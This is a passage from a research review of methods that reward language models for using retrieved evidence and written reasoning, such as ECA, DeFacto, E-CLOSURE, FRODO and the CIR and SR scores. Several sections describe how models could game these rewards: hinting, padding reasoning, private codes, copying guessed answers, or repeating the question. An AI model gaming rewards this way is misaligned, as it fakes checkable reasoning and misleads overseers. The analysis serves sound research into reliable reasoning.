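Rewording a thought or a query can't change Φ unless it changes which documents the search returns. ECA computes the score with a frozen copy of the agent, which it replaces with the updated agent after every batch. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) had used a similar score for an agent that picks documents from a fixed pool, but with a copy that stays frozen throughout training. This keeps the reward stable, but the score then reflects what would have helped the original model, and the current one may need different evidence.

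An agent trained with ECA can search up to three times. The main version, ECA-Horizon, credits search k with all the progress from that point on:

U(k) = [Φ(D₃) − Φ(D₍ₖ₋₁₎)] / 6

where D₃ is the final set of documents and D₍ₖ₋₁₎ is the set before search k. This helps when a search finds only an intermediate fact. One test question asks for the location of the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV. Two 3B agents, one trained with ECA and one on outcomes alone, both found a page that names the country as Cabo Verde. The ECA agent then searched for Cabo Verde's location and answered correctly. The other agent repeated its first query twice and answered "Cabo Verde".

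ECA compares each trajectory with four others for the same question. If the comparison group included the trajectory itself, a single outlier in a group of eight would get a standardised score of 2.47 however much its evidence had helped. ECA also gives no positive credit to a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen. The credit ranges from -0.2 to 0.2 and applies to the search query and the thought before it. The final answer receives only the outcome reward.

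The ablations on the 3B model mostly used ECA-Step, a variant that limits the credit for any single change in Φ:

| Training | Average exact match on seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 37.19 |
| ECA-Horizon | 38.22 |
| ECA-Step | 38.05 |
| ECA-Step, credit on the query only | 35.27 |
| ECA-Step, first search's credit on every token | 36.42 |
| ECA-Step, comparison with the whole group | 36.01 |

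The last three runs also scored the known answer from the documents alone, yet they did worse than training without any such score. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how ECA distributes the credit, not just on having a signal when every answer to a question is wrong. The query-only run had a nonzero signal in 98.0 per cent of such groups and still came last.

None of these runs tests the defence against hints, which would require scoring the known answer from the full dialogue while leaving everything else unchanged. Wang, Wang and colleagues instead compare ECA-Horizon with the published results of TIPS, which it beats by 4.62 points at 3B and 0.91 at 7B. But their own outcome-only agent also beats TIPS by 3.59 points at 3B, so most of the 3B lead must come from other differences in training. Hinting remains a plausible way to game the score, but these experiments don't measure how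 often it happens or how much harm it does.

At 7B, ECA-Horizon's lead over outcome-only GRPO grew to 4.80 points (42.62 against 37.82). That baseline was weak, scoring barely higher than GRPO did at 3B, and ECA-Horizon led the best other method trained under the same conditions by 1.53 points. At 3B, ECA-Horizon also cut the share of runs with a repeated query from 42.4 to 24.8 per cent. Fewer repeated queries can't explain the larger gain at 7B, where the share rose from 0.7 to 8.4 per cent.

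### CARE-3D: scoring before the reasoning

In *CARE-3D*, the agent sends one request to a tool, which returns a list of likely objects, their coordinates, their directions from the viewer, or a highlighted picture. The method then scores the known answer before any reasoning, once with this evidence and once with a placeholder.

Generating the reasoning again without the evidence would add random variation, and keeping the original reasoning could preserve the answer, the same risk as in *Search-G1*. *CARE-3D* avoids both problems by leaving the reasoning out, but then the score can't measure whether the agent reasoned well.

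With a 4B model, the evidence reward raised the overall score on MSQA, a benchmark of questions about indoor scenes, from 62.6 to 63.2. It helped more on Beacon3D's strictest measure, which requires correct answers to every question about an object, raising the score from 22.9 to 25.4. A separate technique that made the agent try neglected tools during training raised the MSQA score more, to 64.7, but the Beacon3D score less, to 23.7. With both techniques, the scores were 65.7 on MSQA and 25.7 on the Beacon3D measure.

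The choice of placeholder also affects performance. Replacing it with random tokens lowered the full method's MSQA score from 65.7 to 62.2. Replacing it with evidence from a different tool lowered the score to 21.2, far below the model's 58.1 before reinforcement learning. *IG-Search* found that comparing against an empty context worked worse than comparing against random documents, because removing text changes the context's length and structure as well as its content. The two findings are compatible, since the random documents in *IG-Search* were real search results rather than random tokens.

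*CARE-3D* also directly tests whether the answers follow the evidence. It altered relevant evidence so that the correct answer changed. The trained model's accuracy fell from 56.8 per cent on the original evidence to 55.9 per cent on the altered evidence, while the accuracy of the model before reinforcement learning fell from 49.7 to 43.4 per cent. Irrelevant edits had almost no effect on either model. This is good evidence that the trained model uses what the tool returns, but not that the evidence reward caused this, because the test didn't include a model trained only on answers and format.

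### Useful evidence and used evidence

ECA and *CARE-3D* measure whether evidence would help the model reach the right answer, not whether the agent's actual answer came from that evidence. Three hypothetical agents searching for the bridge's opening date illustrate the difference. Before the search, each gives 1932 a probability of 0.05. The first finds the passage and answers from it. The second finds the passage but answers 1941, writing that it remembers that date. The third finds nothing and guesses, writing "probably 1932".

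| Agent | Known answer, thoughts visible | Known answer, documents only | Agent's own thoughts and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | 2.89 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Ignores the passage | 0.69 | 2.89 | 0 |
| Finds nothing and guesses | 2.48 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns show the rise in the log probability of 1932 after the search. The third shows how much the probability of the agent's own text falls when the passage is hidden, before any adjustment for length. Scoring from the documents alone removes the reward for guessing, but it gives full credit to the agent that ignored what it found. Scoring the agent's own text, as CTRL-RAG does, distinguishes an agent that read the passage from one that ignored it.

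Giving the second agent full credit is reasonable if only the search receives it, as in ECA, because the search succeeded. *CARE-3D* adds the score to the reward for the whole response, so the false memory also gets some credit, although the answer reward normally counts for much more. Dou found signs of this gap in practice. Over a whole trajectory, the evidence raised the log probability of the correct answer by 4.06 on average when the agent answered correctly, but still by 2.10 when it answered wrongly.

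Adding an outcome reward doesn't solve this problem. If an agent guesses correctly, searches for its guess, and then repeats it, it earns the outcome reward and may also earn credit for the search. A passage can also raise the answer's probability just by mentioning the right year in a different context.

These scores also require a correct answer in a fixed wording. When a question has several accepted answers, ECA scores only the one with the fewest tokens, so a useful document that words the answer differently may earn less credit. For a task with no agreed answer, such as summarising conflicting reports, neither ECA nor *CARE-3D* can calculate a score. CTRL-RAG's contrast could still work there, but only if somebody had marked the supporting documents.

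## Stating how the answer should change when the evidence changes: DeFacto and E-CLOSURE

Sensitivity scores measure how far the probability of an answer falls when the evidence changes, but not which answer replaces it. Suppose someone edits the passage to say the bridge opened in 1941 instead of 1932. A model that switches its answer to 1898 can score as well as one that switches to 1941.

A reward can instead specify the new answer, if the correct one is known. DeFacto makes this easy by hiding the evidence, so the correct answer is always "Unknown". E-CLOSURE changes a fact in the evidence, which is a more demanding test but requires a new correct answer for every edit.

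### Rewarding "Unknown"

Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DeFacto*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three versions of each image:

- the intact image, where the target is the correct answer
- the image with the evidence masked, where the target is "Unknown"
- the image with other regions masked, where the target is again the correct answer

Software places the masks automatically. For the question "What does his shirt say?", a language model lists what to look for, such as the man and his shirt. An object detector finds the matching regions, and a text-recognition program proposes regions that contain writing. Every other candidate region counts as irrelevant. Xu and colleagues used this method on several collections of photographs, charts and documents to build a training set of about 100,000 images.

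The model writes the coordinates of the regions it relies on, then its reasoning and its answer. The answer earns the following reward, in which every Greek letter stands for a positive weight:

| Response | Evidence visible | Evidence masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | −γ_guess − γ_corr |
| Wrong answer | 0 | −γ_guess |
| "Unknown" | −γ_unk | ρ_unk |

Because γ_corr is larger than γ_guess, the penalty for a correct answer without the evidence is more than twice the penalty for a wrong one. The model also receives a reward for following the output format. When the evidence is visible, it receives another reward for naming regions that overlap the evidence but not the irrelevant regions.

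The heavier penalty is meant to discourage answering from memory or a shortcut, but it also applies when the model answers correctly from evidence that the mask missed. If a street name appears on two signs and the detector finds only one, a model that reads the name from the other sign gets the largest penalty. The reward also deliberately trains the model to withhold answers based on prior knowledge, which PAPO encourages only as a side effect. This is more appropriate for a question about the writing on a shirt, which the model has to read from the image, than for one about the weight of a cement truck, which calls for general knowledge.

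The penalties can make wrong answers more probable when the model never responds "Unknown". Xu and colleagues compare four responses to each question. Suppose that, with the evidence masked, three responses are wrong, one is correct and none is "Unknown". If their format rewards are equal, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.5 and the correct answer −1.5, whatever the sizes of the penalties, so the update favors the wrong answers. The full method seems to reduce this risk by including supervised training on the "Unknown" label, which should make that response common before reinforcement learning begins.

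### Missing evidence or visible masks

Without the third version of each image, which masks irrelevant regions, a model could write "Unknown" whenever it saw a mask and otherwise answer from memory. With that version included, this strategy fails because the model loses reward for abstaining on it. The irrelevant-region masks serve as a control, but the procedure doesn't require them to match the evidence masks in size. As printed, the formula masks the whole set of irrelevant regions, which could cover much more of the image than the evidence does. A model might then learn to abstain according to how much of the image is masked.

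To test abstention, Xu and colleagues took 100 questions from each of 15 benchmarks and had people draw boxes around the evidence. When they masked these boxes, the trained model abstained 64.1 per cent of the time. GRIT and DeepEyes, two earlier systems that refer to image regions as they reason, abstained 46.1 and 33.1 per cent of the time. When Xu and colleagues replaced the whole image, their model still abstained 61.4 per cent of the time. They don't specify what they replaced it with, but if it was another ordinary picture, this is good evidence that the model does more than detect masks.

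The paper concludes that the model's correctness genuinely depends on the visual evidence. That is too strong, because the model still gave a definite answer in more than a third of the cases without evidence. Xu and colleagues don't report how often it wrote "Unknown" when they masked only irrelevant regions, which would be the most direct test of whether it was detecting masks. They also didn't train a model without the irrelevant masks, so the effect of these masks is unknown.

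A perfect score on all three versions would not prove that the model reads the evidence. A model could check whether a road sign is visible and, if it is, answer with whatever such signs usually say. It would answer correctly when the sign is visible, abstain when a mask covers the sign, and answer correctly when a mask covers something else. Only a test that changes the words on the sign would show that the model isn't reading them.

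### Where DeFacto's gains come from

DeFacto improved on the original model on all 15 benchmarks, by an average of 5.8 points. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, accuracy rose from 58.9 to 61.7 per cent. So the penalties for answering from memory apparently didn't stop the model from using its knowledge when the image was intact.

On the annotated questions, the model gave a correct answer while pointing to the wrong region in 5.6 per cent of cases, about half the rate of GRIT and DeepEyes. The rest of the breakdown is harder to interpret because the two categories of wrong answer add up to 22.8 per cent, but the model's accuracy of 60.8 per cent implies that 39.2 per cent of its answers were wrong.

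Xu and colleagues also compared several stages of the method. The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks in that comparison and accuracy on the annotated questions.

| Training | Six benchmarks (%) | Annotated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 52.5 |
| Supervised, intact images only | 58.1 | 53.8 |
| Supervised, all three versions | 69.7 | 57.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no counterfactual reward | 71.6 | 56.8 |
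| Full method | 77.6 | 60.8 |

Adding the masked images to supervised training raised the six-benchmark average by 11.6 points, which the paper credits to counterfactual supervision. But supervised training on intact images had cut the model's accuracy on DocVQA, a set of questions about scanned documents, from 92.0 to 51.9. Adding the masked images brought it back up to only 84.3, so they may have helped mainly by limiting the damage from supervised training.

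The last step in the table is more impressive, with a gain of 6 points, but it added both the counterfactual reward and the reward for naming the right regions. Either could explain the gain, and the region reward does not depend on any change to the evidence.

### Sound steps and a wrong answer

In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) use questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. One question is which film has the director who was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that Norman Jewison, who directed *Moonstruck*, was born in 1926 and that Nicole Holofcener, who directed *Please Give*, was born in 1960. It correctly concluded that Jewison was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

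Chu and colleagues use two measures to describe such failures. Local soundness, L, is 1 if the passages and the preceding steps support every substantive step of the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. Global sufficiency is the product

G = A × C

where A is 1 if the reasoning pursues what the question asks, and C is 1 if the claims in the reasoning establish the submitted answer. A response with L = 1 and G = 0 falls into what they call the local-global gap. The trace reliability rate (TRR) is the share of responses with L = 1 and G = 1.

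Neither measure is the same as correctness. If a model misreads a birth date and then reasons correctly from that date to the wrong film, G is 1 and L is 0. Of 2,598 responses that people labelled, 199 were wrong but globally sufficient.

The labelled responses came from three models, which answered the same 866 questions. TRR was 73.7 per cent, and 145 responses fell into the gap. In 69 of these, the reasoning established the right answer but the model submitted another, as in the films example. In 51, the reasoning was directed at the wrong target. Chu and colleagues also tried three standard programs that check claims against evidence. With thresholds set to pass at least 95 per cent of the reliable responses, no program caught more than 11.0 per cent of the 145. These programs compare the text with the passages, but the failures are mismatches between the question and the reasoning, or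 between the reasoning and the answer.

### Preferences that reverse with the input

E-CLOSURE trains a model on three dependencies:

- S, from the evidence to the first reasoning step that relies on it
- T, from the question to the reasoning
- C, from the reasoning to the answer

For S and C, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol changes one fact in a supporting passage, then writes the reasoning and answer that follow from the change. The new reasoning matches the original word for word up to the first step that depends on the changed fact. For T, GPT-5.6 Sol changes the meaning of the question and leaves the passages unchanged.

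A question is kept only if its edited passages support the new answer and no other, and its original passages do not support the new answer. Of 23,000 questions that entered this process, 2,852 remained. The loss was greatest for MuSiQue, a collection of especially difficult questions, where 559 of 15,000 remained. People reviewed a sample of 300 of the remaining questions and approved 290. Specifying the right answer to each edit is therefore feasible, but it discards more questions than asking for "Unknown" every time.

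Let u be the original input and z the output that fits it, and let u′ and z′ be the altered versions. For S, these outputs are single reasoning steps. For T they are whole chains of reasoning, and for C they are answers. With ℓ(z | u) as the average log probability per token of z given u, the two margins are

Δ = ℓ(z | u) − ℓ(z′ | u)

Δ′ = ℓ(z′ | u′) − ℓ(z | u′)

Training pushes both above a target of 0.5. Each margin adds a penalty of

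0.1 log(1 + exp(10(0.5 − margin)))

and the loss includes the average of the six penalties, two for each dependency.

A model that ignores the evidence cannot satisfy both margins. Suppose the rememberer prefers 1932 to 1941 by 2 units of log probability, whichever year is in the passage. Its margins are 2 and −2, and its penalties are almost zero and 2.5. Any fixed preference gives two margins that add up to zero, so they can never both reach 0.5. The reader, whose preference reverses with the passage, can have a margin of 2 both times, with almost no penalty.

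This avoids two problems with rewarding sensitivity. The penalty is below 0.001 once a margin reaches 1, so the model gains almost nothing by exaggerating the difference. And because the passages are always present, the model has no incentive to forget the date or withhold it. The deferrer passes without difficulty. (So does the year-picker, unless an edit also places another year before the right one.)

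The margins alone would not be enough. If the altered passage gives 1941, a model might assign a probability of 0.02 to 1941 and 0.01 to 1932. The margin would be 0.69, but the model would almost certainly write something else. E-CLOSURE therefore also trains the model to produce the complete correct response to the original input, the altered passages and the altered question.

The margins for C keep the original passages and change only the reasoning. If the year is 1932 in the passage but 1941 in the reasoning, training favors the answer 1941. This should prevent mistakes like the one about the films, but it also teaches the model to follow its reasoning over the passage when the two conflict. A model that misreads the passage in its reasoning is then less likely to correct the error in its answer.

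### Dropping one half or one dependency

Chu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-8B, using the same 866 questions and three training runs for each version. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the responses. The first two rows of the table pool their results for each dataset in the same way as the other rows.

| Training | Correct (%) | TRR (%) | Local-global gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and altered examples, no margins | 87.95 | 82.60 | 9.58 |
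| Margins between complete responses | 89.57 | 80.25 | 10.62 |
| E-CLOSURE without S | 88.65 | 83.06 | 7.01 |
| E-CLOSURE without T | 86.64 | 81.22 | 10.39 |
| E-CLOSURE without C | 89.95 | 82.95 | 7.78 |
| E-CLOSURE, margins for original inputs only | 89.49 | 80.45 | 8.78 |
| E-CLOSURE | 92.57 | 87.34 | 6.43 |

Dropping the reversed half of the preferences lowered TRR by 6.89 points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.43 to 9.31). Dropping any one dependency lowered it by between 4.27 and 6.12 points. All these versions still trained on the correct responses to the altered inputs, so examples of the right behavior did not make up for the missing comparisons.

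However, the 6.89 points probably overstate the value of the reversed half. When Chu and colleagues removed some margins, they increased the weight of the rest to keep the total constant. When only the margins for the original inputs were left, this doubled the weight on preferences that a model can satisfy without using the evidence. The result was 2.15 points worse than using no margins, which suggests that the doubled terms themselves did some harm.

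In the same comparison, removing either S or C eliminated nearly all of the benefit, leaving TRR within half a point of training with no margins. The three dependencies may need one another, or the model may be sensitive to the changed weights.

In a separate test, Chu and colleagues measured how often a model's preference reversed when they altered the input. They tested 286 sets of examples that they had used to choose between checkpoints but not to update the model. For S, E-CLOSURE beat the untrained models by only 1.67 points and did no better than training without margins. The models could evidently already adjust a reasoning step to a changed passage, so it is unclear why the S margins mattered so much. For C, the preference reversed in every case with E-CLOSURE, compared with about 30 per cent of cases with margins between complete responses.

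Across three models and three datasets, E-CLOSURE averaged 92.8 per cent correct answers, up from 79.8 before training. Its average TRR was 89.0 per cent, compared with 81.2 for the method using margins between complete responses. This advantage was less certain when people judged responses to 90 questions, at 3.33 points with an interval from −2.22 to 10.00. They also found unsound steps in 35 responses, 14 of which GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the training examples as well as grading the results, so it may also have graded responses that resembled its own more favorably.

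### When the evidence is false

The altered passages in E-CLOSURE are mostly false, and training always rewards the model for following them. This is reasonable for testing whether a model reads the passages, but a model that learned to follow every passage would be easy to mislead.

This can be serious in medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative, along with the clinical trials that answer them. They replaced the treatment's name throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance, producing 809 altered questions. Some came with altered trials that reported benefits from heroin or mustard gas. The nine models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

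Without the trials, the models were more likely to answer "uncertain" about the altered treatments than about the real ones. When shown the trials, they mostly gave the answer the original trials supported. Even when the prompt urged them to be sceptical, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by 13 percentage points or more on average. When the treatment was a toxic substance, up to 80 per cent of responses did not indicate that anything was wrong. Some models explained the problem away, including one that speculated that "SIM card" might mean a flat material that was possibly absorbable or took up very little space.

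For one case, Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations to distinguish everyday objects from medical treatments. After about six mentions of a toaster in the altered trials, the classifier consistently identified the toaster as a treatment. This didn't happen when they inserted the word into random sentences from other trials. The model seems to have first represented the toaster as an everyday object, then stopped doing so as the evidence accumulated.

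Whether the models made a mistake depends on how one interprets the question. The prompts asked what the given studies showed, and a careful reader could report that they showed a benefit from mustard gas. But that reader would also warn against believing the studies, a warning the models rarely gave. Mo and colleagues caution that a higher rate of agreement with the evidence is not necessarily better.

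A doctor who reads good trials of an unfamiliar drug with the invented name "blirbex" should probably accept them, because new drugs have strange names. The doctor should disbelieve the same trials of mustard gas. The models treated the two cases in much the same way. A reward for sensitivity would too, because the formulas for PAPO and EALR have no term for how plausible the evidence is. Naming the correct new answer helps only if whoever names it has already considered whether the model should believe the passage.

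Mo and colleagues tried two fixes. In one, another model flagged implausible evidence. In the other, the tested model answered from memory before it saw the trials. Both fixes made two small models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to follow the trials.

### How far an answer should move

With real questions, nobody knows exactly how confident a model is in something or how much a piece of evidence should change that confidence. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a puzzle game in which both are known. A player must open a locked chest with either a key or a hammer. The key normally works 80 per cent of the time. In a small share of games, v, the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. When the key fails, the cause may therefore be either chance or a changed lock.

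After k failures, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the lock has changed:

π(k) = v / [v + (1 − v) 0.2ᵏ]

If v is 5 per cent, this probability rises to 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. If v is 30 per cent, one failure raises it to 68 per cent. Each failure multiplies the odds of a changed lock by five in both cases, so the evidence is equally strong, but the right response to it depends on the prior.

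It also depends on the payoff. With one attempt left, the key wins with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44 per cent.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games, played by a program that switched to the hammer with probability π(k). They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the outcome. The table shows the probability the models assigned to the hammer.

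| Changed locks | Failures | Bayesian probability | Before reinforcement learning | After | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

Before reinforcement learning, the models matched the Bayesian probabilities almost exactly. Afterwards they did not, because training rewarded good choices rather than accurate beliefs, but every change favoured the better tool. After one failure with a reliable lock, the models were right to become less responsive to the evidence. A bonus for sensitivity would have pushed them to become more responsive.

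So an outcome reward can teach a model how much weight to give noisy evidence without anyone specifying the amount. It worked here because the training games contained bad luck and real changes in the right proportions. A search agent trained only on reliable documents would have no similar chance to learn when to doubt one.

The right response must also occur often enough for training to reinforce it. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues reduced switching in the original games to 1 in 232 decisions after two failures or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Reinforcement learning instead cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by between a quarter and a half. When switching was more frequent, runs tended to learn it for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Across all 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some.

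The outcome depended on how many groups of attempts contained a success with the new tool. If q is the probability that one attempt switches at the right moment and wins, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

Adding this up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which one can estimate before training. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when this number was about 35, and a 90 per cent chance when it was about 80. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of four, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256, because extra wins within a group add little.

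The figure of 35 comes from this game and from models with at most 85 million parameters, so it is weak evidence of how many examples DeFacto needs. But DeFacto has the same underlying problem, because a reward for "Unknown" has no effect until the model writes it. E-CLOSURE avoids this problem by computing the probabilities of prepared answers, so the model doesn't have to produce one.

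## Requiring the answer to pass through written reasoning: CIR and SR

E-CLOSURE trains three dependencies at once, including the answer's dependence on the written reasoning. Other methods focus on that dependence, usually to make answers easier to check. A person who reads a model's reasoning learns little about its answer if the model would have given the same answer whatever it wrote. In the causal graph, these methods try to increase the indirect effect, which is the part of an influence on the answer that passes through the reasoning.

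### FRODO: exchanging the reasoning

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured this effect in twelve language models before they trained for it. They had GPT-4 alter a question, for instance by replacing Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", and collected reasoning for both versions. Then they paired each question with the other's reasoning. With X₀ and R₀ for the original question and its reasoning, and X₁ and R₁ for the altered ones, they calculated

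- indirect effect = accuracy(X₀, R₀) − accuracy(X₀, R₁)
- direct effect = accuracy(X₀, R₀) − accuracy(X₁, R₀)

On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the wrong reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56.3 points but GPT-4's by only 21.0. Paul and colleagues read GPT-4's responses and found that it depended less on the reasoning it was given because it treated the inserted steps as mistakes and carried on with correct ones. A high indirect effect is therefore not always desirable.

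Their training method, FRODO, uses two small models. One writes the reasoning, and the other answers from the question and that reasoning. GPT-3 supplied correct reasoning r for each question, along with counterfactual reasoning r′ that leads to a different answer a′. The writer learns to prefer r to r′. The answering model minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- −log p(a | q, r)
- −log p(a′ | q, r′)
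- max(0, 1 − [h(a | q, r) − h(a | q, r′)])

where h is the model's raw score for an answer before it becomes a probability. A model that ignores the reasoning cannot make both of the first two losses small, because the question is the same and the required answer differs. The last loss asks for a gap of at least 1 between the scores of the correct answer under the two kinds of reasoning. (The paper prints a plus sign before the gap, which would reward the opposite of its stated aim.)

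With T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, FRODO averaged 71.6 per cent on four question sets, compared with 66.6 for ordinary supervised training on GPT-3's reasoning. In a test with GPT-4's reasoning, FRODO raised the indirect effect from 32.2 to 39.9 points on StrategyQA and from 29.2 to 31.2 on QuaRel. Without the loss for a′, the figures were 34.6 and 28.7, so most of the benefit came from training the model to give a different answer when the reasoning differs.

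FRODO requires plausible wrong reasoning for every training question. Its measure, the indirect effect, also doesn't distinguish reasoning from copying. Paul and colleagues noticed that the reasoning supplied for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and that ordinary supervised training taught the model to copy it. A model that copies has a large indirect effect because replacing the reasoning also replaces the answer it copies.

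### CIR: cutting the reasoning short

The measure that Yu and colleagues call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) needs no prepared reasoning. It takes the reasoning that the model wrote, cuts it off after each token in turn, and forces the model to answer at once. Let y be the model's answer, T the number of tokens in its reasoning, and p(k) the probability of y after the first k of them. Then

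CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p(k), p(T)), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p(k) and p(T). If M is a coin with the average of the two probabilities, then

JS = ½D(first coin‖M) + ½D(second coin‖M)

where D is the KL divergence. JS is zero when the probabilities are equal and can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. For probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 it is 0.43. Lowering the 0.05 to 0.0005 raises it only to 0.52, whereas the same change added 4.6 to PAPO's log ratio. CIR therefore offers little reward for endless exaggeration.

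A CIR of zero means that the model was as confident in its answer after one token of reasoning as at the end. It does not show that the answer depends only on the question, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret it, because cutting the reasoning short is only a removal test. A model like the deferrer, which could answer at once but follows its reasoning whenever there is some, would also have a CIR of zero, yet FRODO's exchange would show that different reasoning changes its answer.

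CIR also has no matched control, so some of the fall in probability may come from the disturbance of stopping a model in mid-sentence.

### SR: giving the reasoning to a second model

An answer can depend on reasoning that nobody else can follow, so Yu and colleagues add a measure called Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A program deletes the answer from the reasoning wherever it appears word for word, leaving t′. A second model, the verifier, then says what answer the reasoning leads to, once with the question in view and once without it:

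SR = 1 if answer(q, t′) = answer(t′), and 0 otherwise

The idea is that if the reasoning is complete, the question should add nothing. Replacing the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-4.1-mini gave almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.97.

The printed formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's own answer. The verifier may also reply that it found no answer. If it did so both times, the replies would match and the formula would give completely vague reasoning a perfect score. Yu and colleagues report scores near zero for vague reasoning, so either their code counts these cases as failures or the verifier often worked out the answer when it could see the question.

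The paper acknowledges that SR is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. It can also pass with wrong steps. One sample problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After training, the model described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) and calculated its area as ½ × 6 × 1.5, which is also 4.5. If the final number were deleted, a verifier could still do the multiplication and reach the correct answer.

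### Outcome training on 40 tasks

For the outcome-only experiment described earlier, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and calculations that a program can score. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. On some tasks the reasoning nearly disappeared. By the end of its training on a number puzzle, another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, was writing "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from the instructions.

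This was not necessarily a loss, because the model seems not to have needed written reasoning on the tasks with low scores. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the reasoning model was on average 5 points less accurate than the direct-answer version. Where either score ended higher, it was 18 points more accurate.

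Both scores rose reliably when accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On hard competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11 to 56 per cent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards can therefore produce reasoning that matters when the model can't solve the task without it. On easier tasks, a reward for CIR or SR trains the model to use reasoning it doesn't need, so the argument for the reward depends on the value of having reasoning to check.

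### Adding the scores to the reward

Yu and colleagues added one score at a time to the outcome reward:

- reward = outcome + α SR
- reward = outcome + β CIR

To save computation, the CIR reward used only ten cut points in the reasoning. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. Three further runs with the CIR reward confirmed this, though the outcome-only model learned faster at first. There were no further runs with SR because of the cost of calling the verifier. The rewards did not reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was near zero.

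The best weights were α = 1 and β = 1. The outcome score also runs from 0 to 1, so a wrong answer whose reasoning the verifier can follow gets the same reward as a correct answer whose reasoning it can't follow. CTRL-RAG avoids this by multiplying its contrast by correctness.

The sample responses are mixed. In one task, the model must find the smallest number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained on outcomes alone described a general plan. The model trained with CIR wrote two long lists of mostly three-digit numbers, without showing how they came from the string, and answered 557. The model trained with SR counted 10 swaps for each of the two possible patterns and concluded that the answer was −1 because the counts were equal.

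In a wider check of reasoning quality judged by GPT-4o-mini, both rewards made concrete steps and explicit calculations more common but the wording less varied.

### Delays, private codes and repeated questions

CIR depends on when the model commits to its answer. Suppose the reasoning is 100 tokens long, and the answer has a probability of 0.05 until the decisive step and 0.9 afterwards. If the decisive step ends at token 20, CIR is about 0.09. If it ends at token 90, CIR is about 0.39. A model could therefore raise its CIR by moving general remarks to the front. It could also do so by leaving out any check of the result, because every token written after the answer is settled lowers the average. The per-token margin in *Evidence-RL* instead rewarded deleting connecting words anywhere in the reasoning.

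In Qwen2.5-1.5B, CIR had a 0.70 correlation with reasoning length. This doesn't show whether the longer reasoning contained more real work or more padding.

A model can also raise CIR by writing reasoning that is useless to a reader. It might carry out a calculation in a private code, or pick an answer at random in its reasoning and then copy it. In both cases, the answer would still depend on the text.

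SR has a different weakness. If the reasoning repeats the whole question, the verifier sees the question both times and will usually give the same answer, even if the reasoning contains no steps. Yu and colleagues therefore devised a stricter version, SR−, which also removes paraphrases of the question before the verifier sees the reasoning. Models trained with either reward still improved on SR−, so their gains did not come only from repetition. The experiments used SR− only to evaluate models, so how well it would hold up as a training reward is unknown. SR− may also be too strict on tasks such as rearranging a grid of numbers, where a sound solution has to begin by writing out the grid.

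The following table applies the three measures to an invented question: when did work begin on a bridge that opened in 1932 after eight years of construction?

| Written reasoning | CIR | SR | SR− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 8 from 1932 | High | 1 | 1 |
| The same after a long preamble | Higher | 1 | 1 |
| Does the subtraction in a private code | High | 0 | 0 |
| Picks 1924 at random and copies it | High | 0 | 0 |
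| Repeats the question, with the answer already settled | Near 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Subtracts 8 from 1932, with the answer already settled | Near 0 | 1 | 1 |

SR detects the private code and the random pick. It can't detect the delay, because the verifier reads the finished text and a preamble doesn't make the subtraction harder to follow. CIR is needed for the last row, where the model writes a good explanation of an answer it had already reached. Yu and colleagues didn't report a run that rewarded both measures.

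### Getting the evidence into the reasoning

None of these measures tests whether the reasoning came from the evidence. The model that remembers the date could recall 1932, write it down and answer from what it wrote. If it would not have given the date without writing first, its CIR would be high even though it had not read the passage.

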